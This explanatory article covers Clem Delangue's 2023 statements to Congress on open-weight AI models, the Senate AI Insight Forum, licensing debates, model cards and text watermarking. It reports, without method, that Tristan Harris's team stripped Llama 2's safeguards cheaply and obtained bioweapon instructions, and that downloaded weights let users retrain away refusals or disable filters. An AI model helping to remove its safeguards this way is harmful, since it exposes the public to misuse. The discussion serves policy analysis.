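# Clem Delangue's Hugging Face statement to the first Senate AI Insight Forum

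## The forum and the argument over open models before September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Clement "Clem" Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, gave a written statement to the first AI Insight Forum, a closed-door meeting of United States senators. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, held nine of these forums between September and December to help senators work out how to legislate on AI. His co-hosts were the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. Hugging Face publishes the statement among its policy papers as Delangue's "Senate AI Insight Forum Kickoff Statement". Delangue had already testified in public to a House committee in June.

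Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models, and Delangue was one of the best-known advocates of letting anyone download them. By the summer of 2023 some senators had begun to ask whether that was safe.

### Open and closed models

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and they then determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and adjust its weights further.

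The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. "Open source" has a stricter meaning, which comes from software. People must be free to use, study, change and share the model, and they must also get the materials to do so, including the training code. Few of the famous "open" models of 2023 met that standard, but most people in Washington used "open source" for any model with downloadable weights.

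A hospital that wants a model to summarise its patient notes can train an open-weight model further on those notes and run it on a computer with no internet connection. With a closed service, the hospital has to send the notes to a system that someone else controls, and can change the model only in the ways the developer offers. But a fraudster can also retrain an open-weight model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and the developer will not see it happen. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who abuses ChatGPT, but nobody can cut off access to a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

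In a later interview with Turing Post, Delangue compared open weights to an engine and a closed service to a car. A closed service has extra tools and sometimes several models behind its interface, so comparing it directly with open weights can be misleading. He was talking about performance, but the difference also matters for safety, because a company that runs a service can add filters and monitoring around the model, while the weights alone include neither.

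### Hugging Face in 2023

ETCentric's *Big Tech Firms Propel Hugging Face to $4.5 Billion Valuation* (2023) compared the New York company to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. Developers put models, datasets and code on Hugging Face's site, where others can find and use them for free. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Hugging Face has earned money from sources including fees, referral revenue from cloud-computing partners and a paid expert-support programme that it later cut back.

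On 24 August 2023, just under three weeks before the forum, Hugging Face announced that it had raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, more than double its valuation a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding*. The valuation was reportedly 100 times annualised revenue (Fortune, 2023), which would put revenue at only about $45 million a year, so investors were betting on the company's future growth.

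Those investors are a little surprising for a company that stands for openness. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) named Amazon, Google, IBM and Salesforce, along with the chip makers Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD. Google and Amazon were building closed models, but they also rented out the cloud computers on which customers run open ones. The chip makers could sell to developers of both kinds. The round looks more like a hedge by companies that expected to profit either way than an alliance for open AI.

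Delangue's company, Hugging Face, needs people to publish models, and a law that made publishing them difficult would have cut off its supply of models. That is a good reason to check his factual claims against sources with less at stake, but it doesn't make the claims false. Other companies had interests too, and a firm that sold access to a closed model had its own reasons to find open release alarming. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that the executives' recommendations to the Senate largely matched what was good for their companies.

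Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Delangue had both attended the 2023 forum. Huang (2026) promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

### How LLaMA brought the question to Washington

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a family of language models called LLaMA. It used gated access for the weights, meaning that researchers had to apply and Meta decided who could download them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get them. In March a group at Stanford University spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, which followed instructions roughly as well as one of OpenAI's commercial models in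 the group's own preliminary tests.

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before it released LLaMA. The two led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They wrote that ChatGPT had refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, while LLaMA had produced one.

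The example fairly shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard that a closed competitor had, but not that it gave swindlers much they didn't have before, since anyone can write a begging letter. A stronger case against the release would have needed a harm that was hard to cause without the model. The senators granted that open software has real benefits. They complained that Meta seemed to have given little thought to what would happen once the weights got out, and the leak itself was decent evidence of that.

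On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta opened up further by releasing Llama 2, which the public could download free for research and most commercial purposes. Meta had put more work into safety training this time. The licence still carried conditions, including that the very largest technology companies ask Meta's permission, so Llama 2 was open-weight and not open-source in the strict sense, although Meta called it open source.

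Blumenthal and Hawley meanwhile moved towards licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. In the week of the forum, they were promoting a plan for a new oversight body that could audit high-risk AI systems before granting a licence. Licensing is more awkward for open models than for closed ones. A regulator can order OpenAI to change or withdraw a service, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't change or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

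In an interview with TIME, Delangue responded to worries of this kind by saying that Hugging Face can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading. TIME called the rise of open-source AI a potential double-edged sword, because abusers get the same capabilities as everyone else. Community standards give Hugging Face control over its own site, which matters because so many people use it. But LLaMA had first leaked through a file-sharing link on a message board, where Hugging Face's rules did not apply.

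### The forum on 13 September

Schumer had announced the forums in June, along with what he called the SAFE Innovation Framework, which MIT Technology Review (2023) noted was a set of priorities and not a bill. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* expands the acronym as security, accountability, foundations (by which Schumer meant democratic values) and explain. Schumer added forums to the usual hearings because he thought AI was too complicated and moved too fast for hearings alone. The committees would still write the laws, and Schumer told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* that the forums would give them the knowledge to do it.

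VentureBeat printed the full guest list of 22. Twelve ran, had run or had co-founded technology companies, including Zuckerberg, Huang, Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The other ten were three union leaders, two heads of civil rights organisations, two heads of trade associations and three researchers or critics of the industry. Few of the twelve had as direct a stake in open release as Zuckerberg and Delangue, and of the two, only Delangue had a business built mainly on hosting other people's models.

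*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counted more than 65 senators at the forum, about two thirds of the chamber. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Two three-hour sessions were planned. Seddiq wrote beforehand, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that some executives would leave at lunch and send deputies to the second session.

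Senators could not question the guests directly. Schumer had wanted it that way from the start. At an event in New York that summer, he said the experts would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". The organisers also kept out the press and the public. The result Schumer publicised afterwards was that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. That is not much of a consensus, since the question left open what the government should do, and the guests disagreed about that.

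### The argument over secrecy

The complaints came from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, told reporters that she did not understand why the press had to stay outside, and objected that senators sat there without asking questions. John Thune, then the Senate's second-ranking Republican, also objected to the lack of questions, in NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". His fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn thanked Schumer for organising the day, then said that Congress had always done its business "in the sunshine", in a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023).

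Others objected to the guest list. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could speak for the public. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, wrote that it was the room you assemble when your staff want pictures with celebrities. Delangue had some sympathy with this view. Before the forum he posted that the guest list "might not be the most representative and inclusive", and promised to pass on what he heard from a broad range of people, especially about openness, transparency, inclusiveness and the distribution of power.

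Schumer argued in his defence that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, and that for the first meeting he wanted them to talk in an "unvarnished" way. He compared the process to the one that produced the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and said that some later forums could be public. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he called the group "very balanced". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies bias in algorithms and the only academic on the list, partly agreed, saying the organisers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be".

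The argument that privacy encourages candour has some merit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct in private, but that nobody can then hold them to what they said. The forum's format removed much of the benefit, though, because a chief executive's three minutes of prepared remarks are unlikely to be very candid. Meta also published Zuckerberg's remarks on its website as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023). The closed doors mostly hid the discussion, where the guests answered one another.

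The public has only partial accounts of that part. Some guests talked to reporters on their way out, and one outlined for the Associated Press who had argued what, speaking anonymously because of the forum's rules (Jalonick and O'Brien 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). The written statements therefore matter, because they are signed and anyone can compare them. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's Senate office, collected the papers from the October meeting, and the news site Tech Policy Press gathered statements from across the series. One reader used that collection to compare how large technology companies and unions framed privacy (*{Resource} AI Insight Forum Testimonies*).

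Delangue's written statement is good evidence of what he wanted Congress to have on file, but weaker evidence of what he said aloud in three minutes, and no evidence that any senator changed their mind. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, described the company's aims that week to MIT Technology Review. She said it wanted more public research infrastructure. She named the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, and funding for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data. She also wanted Congress to protect open-source developers' work and to recognise that it made AI safer. Delangue had explained the reasoning behind that last request to the House in June.

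## What Delangue told Congress in 2023

Delangue's September statement received little attention in coverage of the forum. Miller compiled the material that came out of each meeting but listed no written statements from guests at the first, although Schumer's office posted the guests' papers from the second. In an account carried by Fortune (2023), an attendee said it was Zuckerberg who brought up open and closed models.

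The arguments below therefore come from Delangue's House testimony of 22 June and from interviews, not from the September statement. They are good evidence of what he believed that year, but he may have made different points to the Senate.

### The case for access

Delangue testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at a hearing on AI and the national interest. The other witnesses were Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi; Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard; and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown. Delangue opened by saying that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", as VentureBeat reported. He credited them with the progress of the whole field and gave the example of PyTorch, a free software library, originally from Meta, that researchers use to build and train models.

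Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, made the same point about ChatGPT, noting that it depends on the transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017. He was right about the history, but it doesn't fully support the case for open weights. OpenAI took an idea from Google's paper and then spent heavily to train its own models. A senator could value the publication of the transformer paper and still oppose releasing GPT-4's weights.

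Delangue argued that openness can make AI safer because outsiders who can access a model and its data can audit it, find its risks and work on reducing them. When a company closes a system completely, he wrote, researchers, auditors and democratic institutions often can't examine it, and illegal or harmful training data can stay hidden. He granted that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, but added that people can misuse any system, however open or closed, so every system needs safeguards.

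Later evidence supported Delangue's point about hidden data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of image links used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel could run this search because LAION-5B was public, whereas outsiders could not have searched a closed developer's private data in the same way.

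The last step is weaker because a developer can do more about misuse of some systems than of others, even though people can misuse every system. That difference is why LLaMA worried Blumenthal and Hawley.

Delangue also argued on economic grounds that policy should encourage "breadth", meaning many people finding uses for AI in their own fields, and not only "depth", meaning a few companies improving the most capable models. People in different professions would have to experiment with models and adapt them to learn where AI helped with their work. He wrote that a few rich organisations dominated AI and gave others little or no access to their new systems, even those built on open research.

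### Ethical openness

Hugging Face addressed the tension between open and closed through what Delangue called ethical openness. It combines institutional policies such as documentation, technical safeguards such as restrictions on who can download a model, and community safeguards such as moderation. He treated openness as a matter of degree. Solaiman, his policy director, had described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose every component is public.

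The main form of documentation is the model card, a standard page where a developer describes a model's intended uses, training, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, had led the team that proposed model cards when she worked at Google. Delangue told the House that Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 of them. He wanted similar documents for datasets and for how a project makes decisions. As an example of documenting decisions, he gave the governance card for BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow to build an open code-writing model.

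The number of model cards doesn't show what developers write on them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues later read about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024), and found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which are most of the parts an auditor would want. Delangue also claimed, without giving evidence, that writing down serious risks discourages developers from continuing in an unsafe direction. LLaMA is a partial counterexample, since Meta warned in the model card that the model could produce toxic content and released it anyway.

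Gated access, which Meta had used for LLaMA, is the main technical safeguard in Delangue's account. In an interview published in September, he gave the example of sharing a model only for research (TIME, 2023). Gating keeps out casual misusers and records who has the file, but it relies on every approved user not to share it. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began giving researchers access.

He listed two other technical safeguards in June: a program for detecting text written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion. Rando, Paleka and colleagues examined the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) and found that it blocked sexual images but not violence or gore. The filter is both a good and an awkward example for him, because its public code allowed researchers to find this flaw but also allowed anyone who ran Stable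 Diffusion on their own computer to switch the filter off.

Hugging Face's handling of GPT-4chan is a precedent for community moderation. A YouTuber had trained the model on posts from 4chan's politics board, and in June 2022 Hugging Face quickly cut off downloads after AI researchers objected. The model became harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

Delangue added a legal tool, the Open Responsible AI Licence. It lets people use and alter a model but forbids certain harmful uses, which gives the developer grounds to sue. A model under this licence isn't open source in the strict sense, because open-source licences can't restrict what people use the software for. The licence probably matters to a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it seems very unlikely to stop a fraudster.

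These measures make careless misuse less likely and give outsiders more to examine. They do little to stop a determined person who already has the weights. Delangue did not claim otherwise in June, but he also never said which models, if any, would be too dangerous to release openly under this system.

### The watermarking research

To show that openness helps safety research, Delangue cited work at the University of Maryland on watermarks for AI-written text. A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that a reader won't notice but a program can detect. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described their method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

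A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it picks one of the high-scoring tokens. The Maryland method uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before it picks. The lists change at every step, so no word is always green. When only one word makes sense, its score is so high that the bonus doesn't change the choice.

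Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can test a passage by counting its green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary writing will land on green about half the time. For a passage of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would give. In a passage of 200 tokens chance gives about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. The researchers used a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token passage passes with 129 green tokens. Ordinary writing would get there by luck roughly once in 30,000 passages.

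The team tried this on OPT, a family of language models that Meta had released in 2022. They had the weights, so they could see and change the scores at every step, as the method required. A ChatGPT user at the time got only the finished text. Delangue's testimony also linked to a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), in which the Maryland group could still detect the watermark after people had paraphrased the text, although they then needed about 800 tokens on average.

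So Delangue had a real example of outsiders using a downloadable model to develop a safeguard. For two reasons, it supports a weaker claim than he wanted.

Meta's licence for OPT ruled out commercial use, and researchers had to apply for the largest version. OPT was therefore not open source in the strict sense, although Delangue called it that. The Maryland team needed access as researchers, so a rule that gave access to researchers but not the public would have served them just as well.

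The other problem is that the watermark is an extra step in the software that runs the model, so someone who runs downloaded weights can leave it out. OpenAI or Google could add that step to everything their services produce. This makes the watermark much easier to enforce on a closed model, even though it was easier to invent with an open one.

### The Stanford scores

Delangue's other main piece of evidence was *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford had published a week before he testified. It scored ten developers' main models from 0 to 4 on each of 12 requirements from the European Parliament's draft of the law, using only public information. The highest possible total was 48.

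| Model | Developer | Could outsiders get the weights? | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | Yes | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Yes | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | No | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | No | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | No | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Stability AI | Yes | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | By application | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | No | 8 |
| Claude | Anthropic | No | 7 |
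| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | No | 5 |

Delangue told the House that many developers scored below 25% and that only BigScience scored above 75%. This overstated the results in his favour, since three of the ten developers scored below 25% and BigScience scored exactly 75%. BigScience was also partly his own project. Hugging Face had organised the collaboration, which included more than a thousand researchers, and he called it "Hugging Face's BigScience" in his testimony.

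The overall pattern tends to support him. The four models whose weights outsiders could get averaged 27 points, and the six closed ones averaged about 16. But PaLM 2 and GPT-4 both beat LLaMA and Stable Diffusion, so downloadable weights didn't guarantee a good score. BLOOM probably came top because its makers had documented it unusually well. Unlike most companies that release weights, they had set out to run an open scientific project.

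Delangue mentioned that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scored highest on disclosure. It got 19 of the 20 points available for describing data and computing. He did not mention that the Stanford researchers he was citing also wrote that open releases make it hard to monitor or control how people use a model, and that the more closed developers did better on the requirements about deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 points out of 12. This is the same trade-off as with the watermark.

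The scores are also a poor measure of the kind of safety the senators were worried about. Because the researchers used only public information, a company that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private would score badly. A developer could get full marks on several requirements by honestly describing a dangerous model. The study is decent evidence that open projects disclose more to the public, especially about their data, but it doesn't show whether releasing weights leads to more or less harm.

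### What he asked for

In June, Delangue asked for detailed documentation of models, datasets and the other important parts of an AI system, written for many kinds of readers. He also wanted better ways to measure risk, particularly for effects such as bias and environmental impact, where he thought evaluation was weak. This work would require money and shared places for testing. Companies would also have to disclose where and how they used their systems so that researchers knew which tests were most urgent.

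The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would do much of this work, and Delangue asked Congress to give it more funding. NIST had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. He wanted the agency to write versions of it for widely used kinds of systems, such as language models, because he thought general guidance was hard to apply. NIST later drafted a version for generative AI, and Hugging Face commented on it in June 2024.

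He also backed the National AI Research Resource (the plan to share computing power and data with researchers) and support for small companies doing research in the public interest. He suggested that such programmes should cover access to AI systems as well as computers. This is one of the more interesting ideas in the testimony, since a university with plenty of computing power still can't study a model if the developer won't allow it. He left open whether that access should include closed models.

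It isn't clear how much of this he wanted Congress to make compulsory. He put "mandates" in the heading of the section on documentation, but he didn't say there who would enforce them or what would happen to a developer who ignored them. He took no position on licensing, although Sam Altman had proposed it to a Senate subcommittee five weeks earlier. He also never mentioned China in the written testimony, which is surprising for a hearing about the national interest.

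Everything he asked for would also have suited Hugging Face. The company already hosted the documents he recommended, and researchers with new public computing power would have needed models. Most of the requests still seem sensible. NIST's work on evaluation would have been useful to senators whether they wanted strict licensing or no new rules.

By the week of the forum, the company was also asking Congress to protect open-source developers. Solaiman added this request while repeating the earlier ones about NIST and the research resource. Delangue had praised open development in June but had not asked in writing for legal protection for it. By the time Solaiman added this request, Blumenthal and Hawley were promoting their licensing plan, which may help explain the change.

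### The argument about power

Delangue was blunter with journalists than in his written testimony. TIME asked him about the argument that advanced AI is safer in the hands of a few companies because they are easier to control. He answered that the biggest risk was "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". Companies might mean well, he said, but they exist to make a profit. He said that spreading the technology would create "counterpowers" and would also help governments, because regulators need to understand the technology to regulate it.

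Delangue made a similar argument in POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, saying that open-source AI was safe and was necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. He also made this argument in his spoken remarks to the House. Combessie (2023), in *The Open-Source AI Imperative*, picked out Delangue's points about avoiding "black box" systems and counterbalancing big companies. Combessie was a sympathetic listener, since he was writing on the blog of Giskard, which sells tools for testing AI models.

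The claim about regulators is the easiest to test, and regulators don't need open weights to inspect a model. Drug companies show regulators trial data that the public never sees, and a government could demand similar access to closed AI models. Delangue's best reply would be that such inspections need legal powers and expert staff, and American agencies had little of either for AI in 2023. Open models let universities and independent researchers do some of the checking in the meantime. That is fair, but it applies only to the models that companies choose to release, and the most capable ones at the time were closed.

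His point about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. If only three or four companies can build and study advanced AI, everyone else, including the government, depends on their honesty and good judgement. Someone can accept that and still worry about what a criminal could do with a model that nobody can recall. TIME asked Delangue about criminal misuse, and he answered by describing the danger of concentrated power. He never explained how to compare the two.

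Hugging Face also responded to the UK Parliament's inquiry into large language models in the same month as the forum, and Solaiman gave evidence in person to the House of Lords in November. That month, Mitchell attended the fourth Senate forum, which covered AI in areas such as health and finance. She told Miller afterwards that she would have liked more time on data, including people's consent to its use and better ways to measure it before training, so that developers wouldn't have to fix problems later. She also hoped for rules that protected individuals, since corporations were already "good at protecting themselves".

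## The disagreement over open models at the forum

As far as anyone outside the room can tell, Mark Zuckerberg was the main defender of open models on 13 September. He and Delangue both wanted people to be able to download AI models. But Meta disclosed less than Delangue had asked for in June, and Zuckerberg was more willing to say when he might stop releasing models openly.

### Zuckerberg's version of openness

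Zuckerberg told the forum that Meta were "not zealots" about open models. He said the company kept some of its work closed and thought closed models were good too. He wanted American companies to set the technical standard that the world builds on, and pointed out that the next leading open model after Meta's came from Abu Dhabi. He said Meta could build safeguards into a model before releasing it, and that cloud companies could add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". He also argued that open-source software is safer because more people look for its flaws and share the fixes, and that free access helps smaller businesses compete. He said Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems ever got close to superintelligence.

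The comparison with software only partly works. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source software can usually identify the faulty lines and rewrite them. The largest version of Llama 2 is a list of 70 billion numbers, and nobody can spot a flaw by reading them. Outsiders with the weights could test the model more thoroughly than a closed one, but fixing the flaws they found usually meant training it further.

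In July, Meta released Llama 2's weights with a model card, a paper describing the model's safety testing, and a guide to responsible use. It was more open with these weights than with those of the first LLaMA in February, but it disclosed less about the training data. Meta had listed the main datasets behind the first LLaMA. For Llama 2, it did not release the training data and said only that the data came from publicly available sources and not from Meta's own products.

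Much of Delangue's case in June was about documentation. Nobody could search Llama 2's training data for illegal images, as Thiel later did with LAION-5B. If Congress had required the dataset documentation that Delangue wanted, Llama 2 would probably not have complied, while a closed developer that described its data properly would have met the requirement.

### The closed labs

Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Clark all came from companies that kept their best models closed, but they didn't share a position on open ones.

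OpenAI published some of its earlier models, including GPT-2 in 2019. It later backed away from openness as "just not wise", a phrase Confino (2023) recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* when Llama 2 came out. Altman (2023) said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, for a hearing in May, that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Offering the models as a service helped protect OpenAI's intellectual property and let the company watch for misuse and act on it. Commercial and safety reasons both supported this approach, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each one counted.

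Altman did not want to restrict every open model, though. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he signed six days after that hearing, proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. On the day of the forum, he told reporters that some things were "totally fine open source and great" but that "we may not want to" release some future ones, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald.

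Altman's position is closer to Zuckerberg's than the rivalry between their companies suggests. Both thought open release was fine for some models but might be wrong for later ones. Altman wanted public authorities to oversee the most powerful models, while Zuckerberg talked as though Meta would decide for itself when to reconsider. Neither gave senators a usable definition of when open release would stop being acceptable.

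Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee the day before the forum. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) backed their licensing plan for the most capable models. He listed the effect on open-source models among the issues Congress still had to think through, but did not offer a solution. Microsoft had commercial interests on both sides of the disagreement, since it was also Meta's preferred partner for the release of Llama 2.

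In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) of Anthropic told the United Nations Security Council in July that the world could not leave AI development "solely to private sector actors". He wanted governments to build up their own expertise. Delangue also worried about a few companies holding all the power, but he wanted to spread models widely.

Pichai talked at the forum about how AI could help with health and energy problems, according to *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’* (Kang, 2023). That doesn't put him on either side of the disagreement over open models. His company, Google, kept PaLM 2 closed but had just invested in Hugging Face.

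### The dispute over licensing

Besides licences, Blumenthal and Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable when their products invaded people's privacy, violated civil rights or endangered the public, as Blumenthal explained at the hearing on 12 September (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). It would also give researchers access to data, which Delangue would presumably have liked.

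Smith compared the licence to a driving licence, in that a company could not make its model available until it had passed. In May, Altman had suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also told senators that he was not proposing licensing for what models could already do, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so it probably wouldn't have needed a licence under Altman's proposal.

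Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed licensing at the forum, according to the attendee who spoke to Jalonick and O'Brien. IBM wanted government to regulate what people do with AI. In May, its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, had asked senators for rules on "specific use cases, not regulating the technology itself", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. For example, the same language model can sort job applications and write birthday poems. Under IBM's approach, a company would have to test the model for bias only when using it for hiring, while a licence for the model would cover both uses.

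IBM's approach works well when the user is a bank or a hospital, because a regulator can find the user and inspect what it does. It works much less well against criminals, who hide how they plan to use a model. This is the best argument for putting some of the rules on the model itself.

IBM, which had just invested in Hugging Face, also had reasons to favor open models. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, IBM called open innovation the best way to deal with safety concerns, according to ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Licensing could easily have hurt open developers, since a university group would have had more trouble than Microsoft paying for lawyers and handling the paperwork.

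The bigger difficulty for open models was what a licence might require after release. Developers of open models can test them before release as well as developers of closed models can. But Smith also suggested monitoring models once they were in use and, in some cases, requiring developers to know who their customers were, as banks must. Developers of highly capable models could run them only in licensed data centres. OpenAI could probably do all of this for GPT-4, but Meta couldn't do it for a copy of Llama 2 on a stranger's computer. Applied strictly, such rules would effectively ban the open release of every model they covered, even if they didn't mention open source.

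Krishna's alternative could have caused the same problem. A month after the forum, he told an interviewer in *IBM CEO* that the law should hold the makers of AI accountable, including IBM. An open developer can accept a law that makes it pay when it has tested a model carelessly, but very few companies would publish weights if they had to pay for whatever a stranger does with an altered copy. IBM was still asking for both accountability and support for open innovation in 2025, according to the Daily Tribune (2025), and whether the two are compatible depends largely on which kind of accountability IBM means.

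Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, raised a more basic doubt at the 12 September hearing. He said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because many models were already open and other countries were building their own. He was right that American licensing could not recall those models. Licensing could still have affected models that American companies had not yet trained, the ones Altman said worried him.

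Support for strict rules did not last. Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Transcript* that by May 2025 Altman and Smith were urging senators to take a hands-off approach.

### Harris, Zuckerberg and Llama 2

Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the harms of technology. He told the forum that his team had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting described this exchange anonymously to the Washington Post, and Meta declined to comment. In its podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), the Center confirmed that Harris had criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown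 Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* later reported that Zuckerberg's reply made people laugh.

In his reported reply, Zuckerberg addressed only one of Harris's two claims. He did not dispute that the safeguards could be removed cheaply, although safeguards were one of his reasons for thinking open release was responsible. His reply is also slightly at odds with that reason, because if a model does no harm by repeating what is already online, Meta gained little by training it to withhold that information.

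Still, Zuckerberg was right to ask about what researchers call marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. In a made-up example, ten people a year attempt some kind of attack using search engines and textbooks, and one succeeds. If one still succeeds after a model comes out, the release has added no risk, however alarming the model's answers look. If two succeed, the marginal risk is one extra successful attack a year, and someone has to decide whether the model's benefits outweigh it.

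How much risk a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. By September 2023 people could already download other language models, so Meta could argue that releasing Llama 2 made little difference. But the next developer could then make the same argument by pointing to Llama 2, and the one after that by pointing to its successor. Each release might add only a little risk, yet the total could become large without any company making a decision that looked reckless.

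To support his claim, Harris would first have needed an expert to check that the instructions were correct and complete. Language models in 2023 often stated false things confidently, and instructions that don't work are little help to an attacker. He would then have needed to compare two groups of non-experts, one using only the internet and the other also using the altered model, with specialists judging how far each group got. A third group using an ordinary closed model would have shown whether the problem was open release or language models in general.

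Zuckerberg would have needed the same experiment to show no meaningful difference. Even if the facts are somewhere online, a beginner has to find them, tell the good sources from the bad ones and work out what is missing, and a model might help with all of that. He would also have needed to repeat the experiment for each more capable model, because a good result for Llama 2 would be weak evidence about its successors.

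Neither man seems to have offered evidence of this kind at the forum. Zuckerberg was probably right that Llama 2 added little, given how limited it was. But if he was wrong, Meta couldn't take the model back. People had downloaded it about 30 million times by late September, according to Meta's figure in *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'", which is a fair complaint even if Meta's decision was correct.

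### Why both sides could support outside assessment

After the unanimous show of hands for a government role, Schumer said outside the room that voluntary promises were not enough, because "rogue companies" would ignore them and drag standards down for everyone (*TRANSCRIPT*). The guests still disagreed about who should regulate. Miller recorded that some called for a new AI agency, while others wanted to rely on existing bodies such as NIST.

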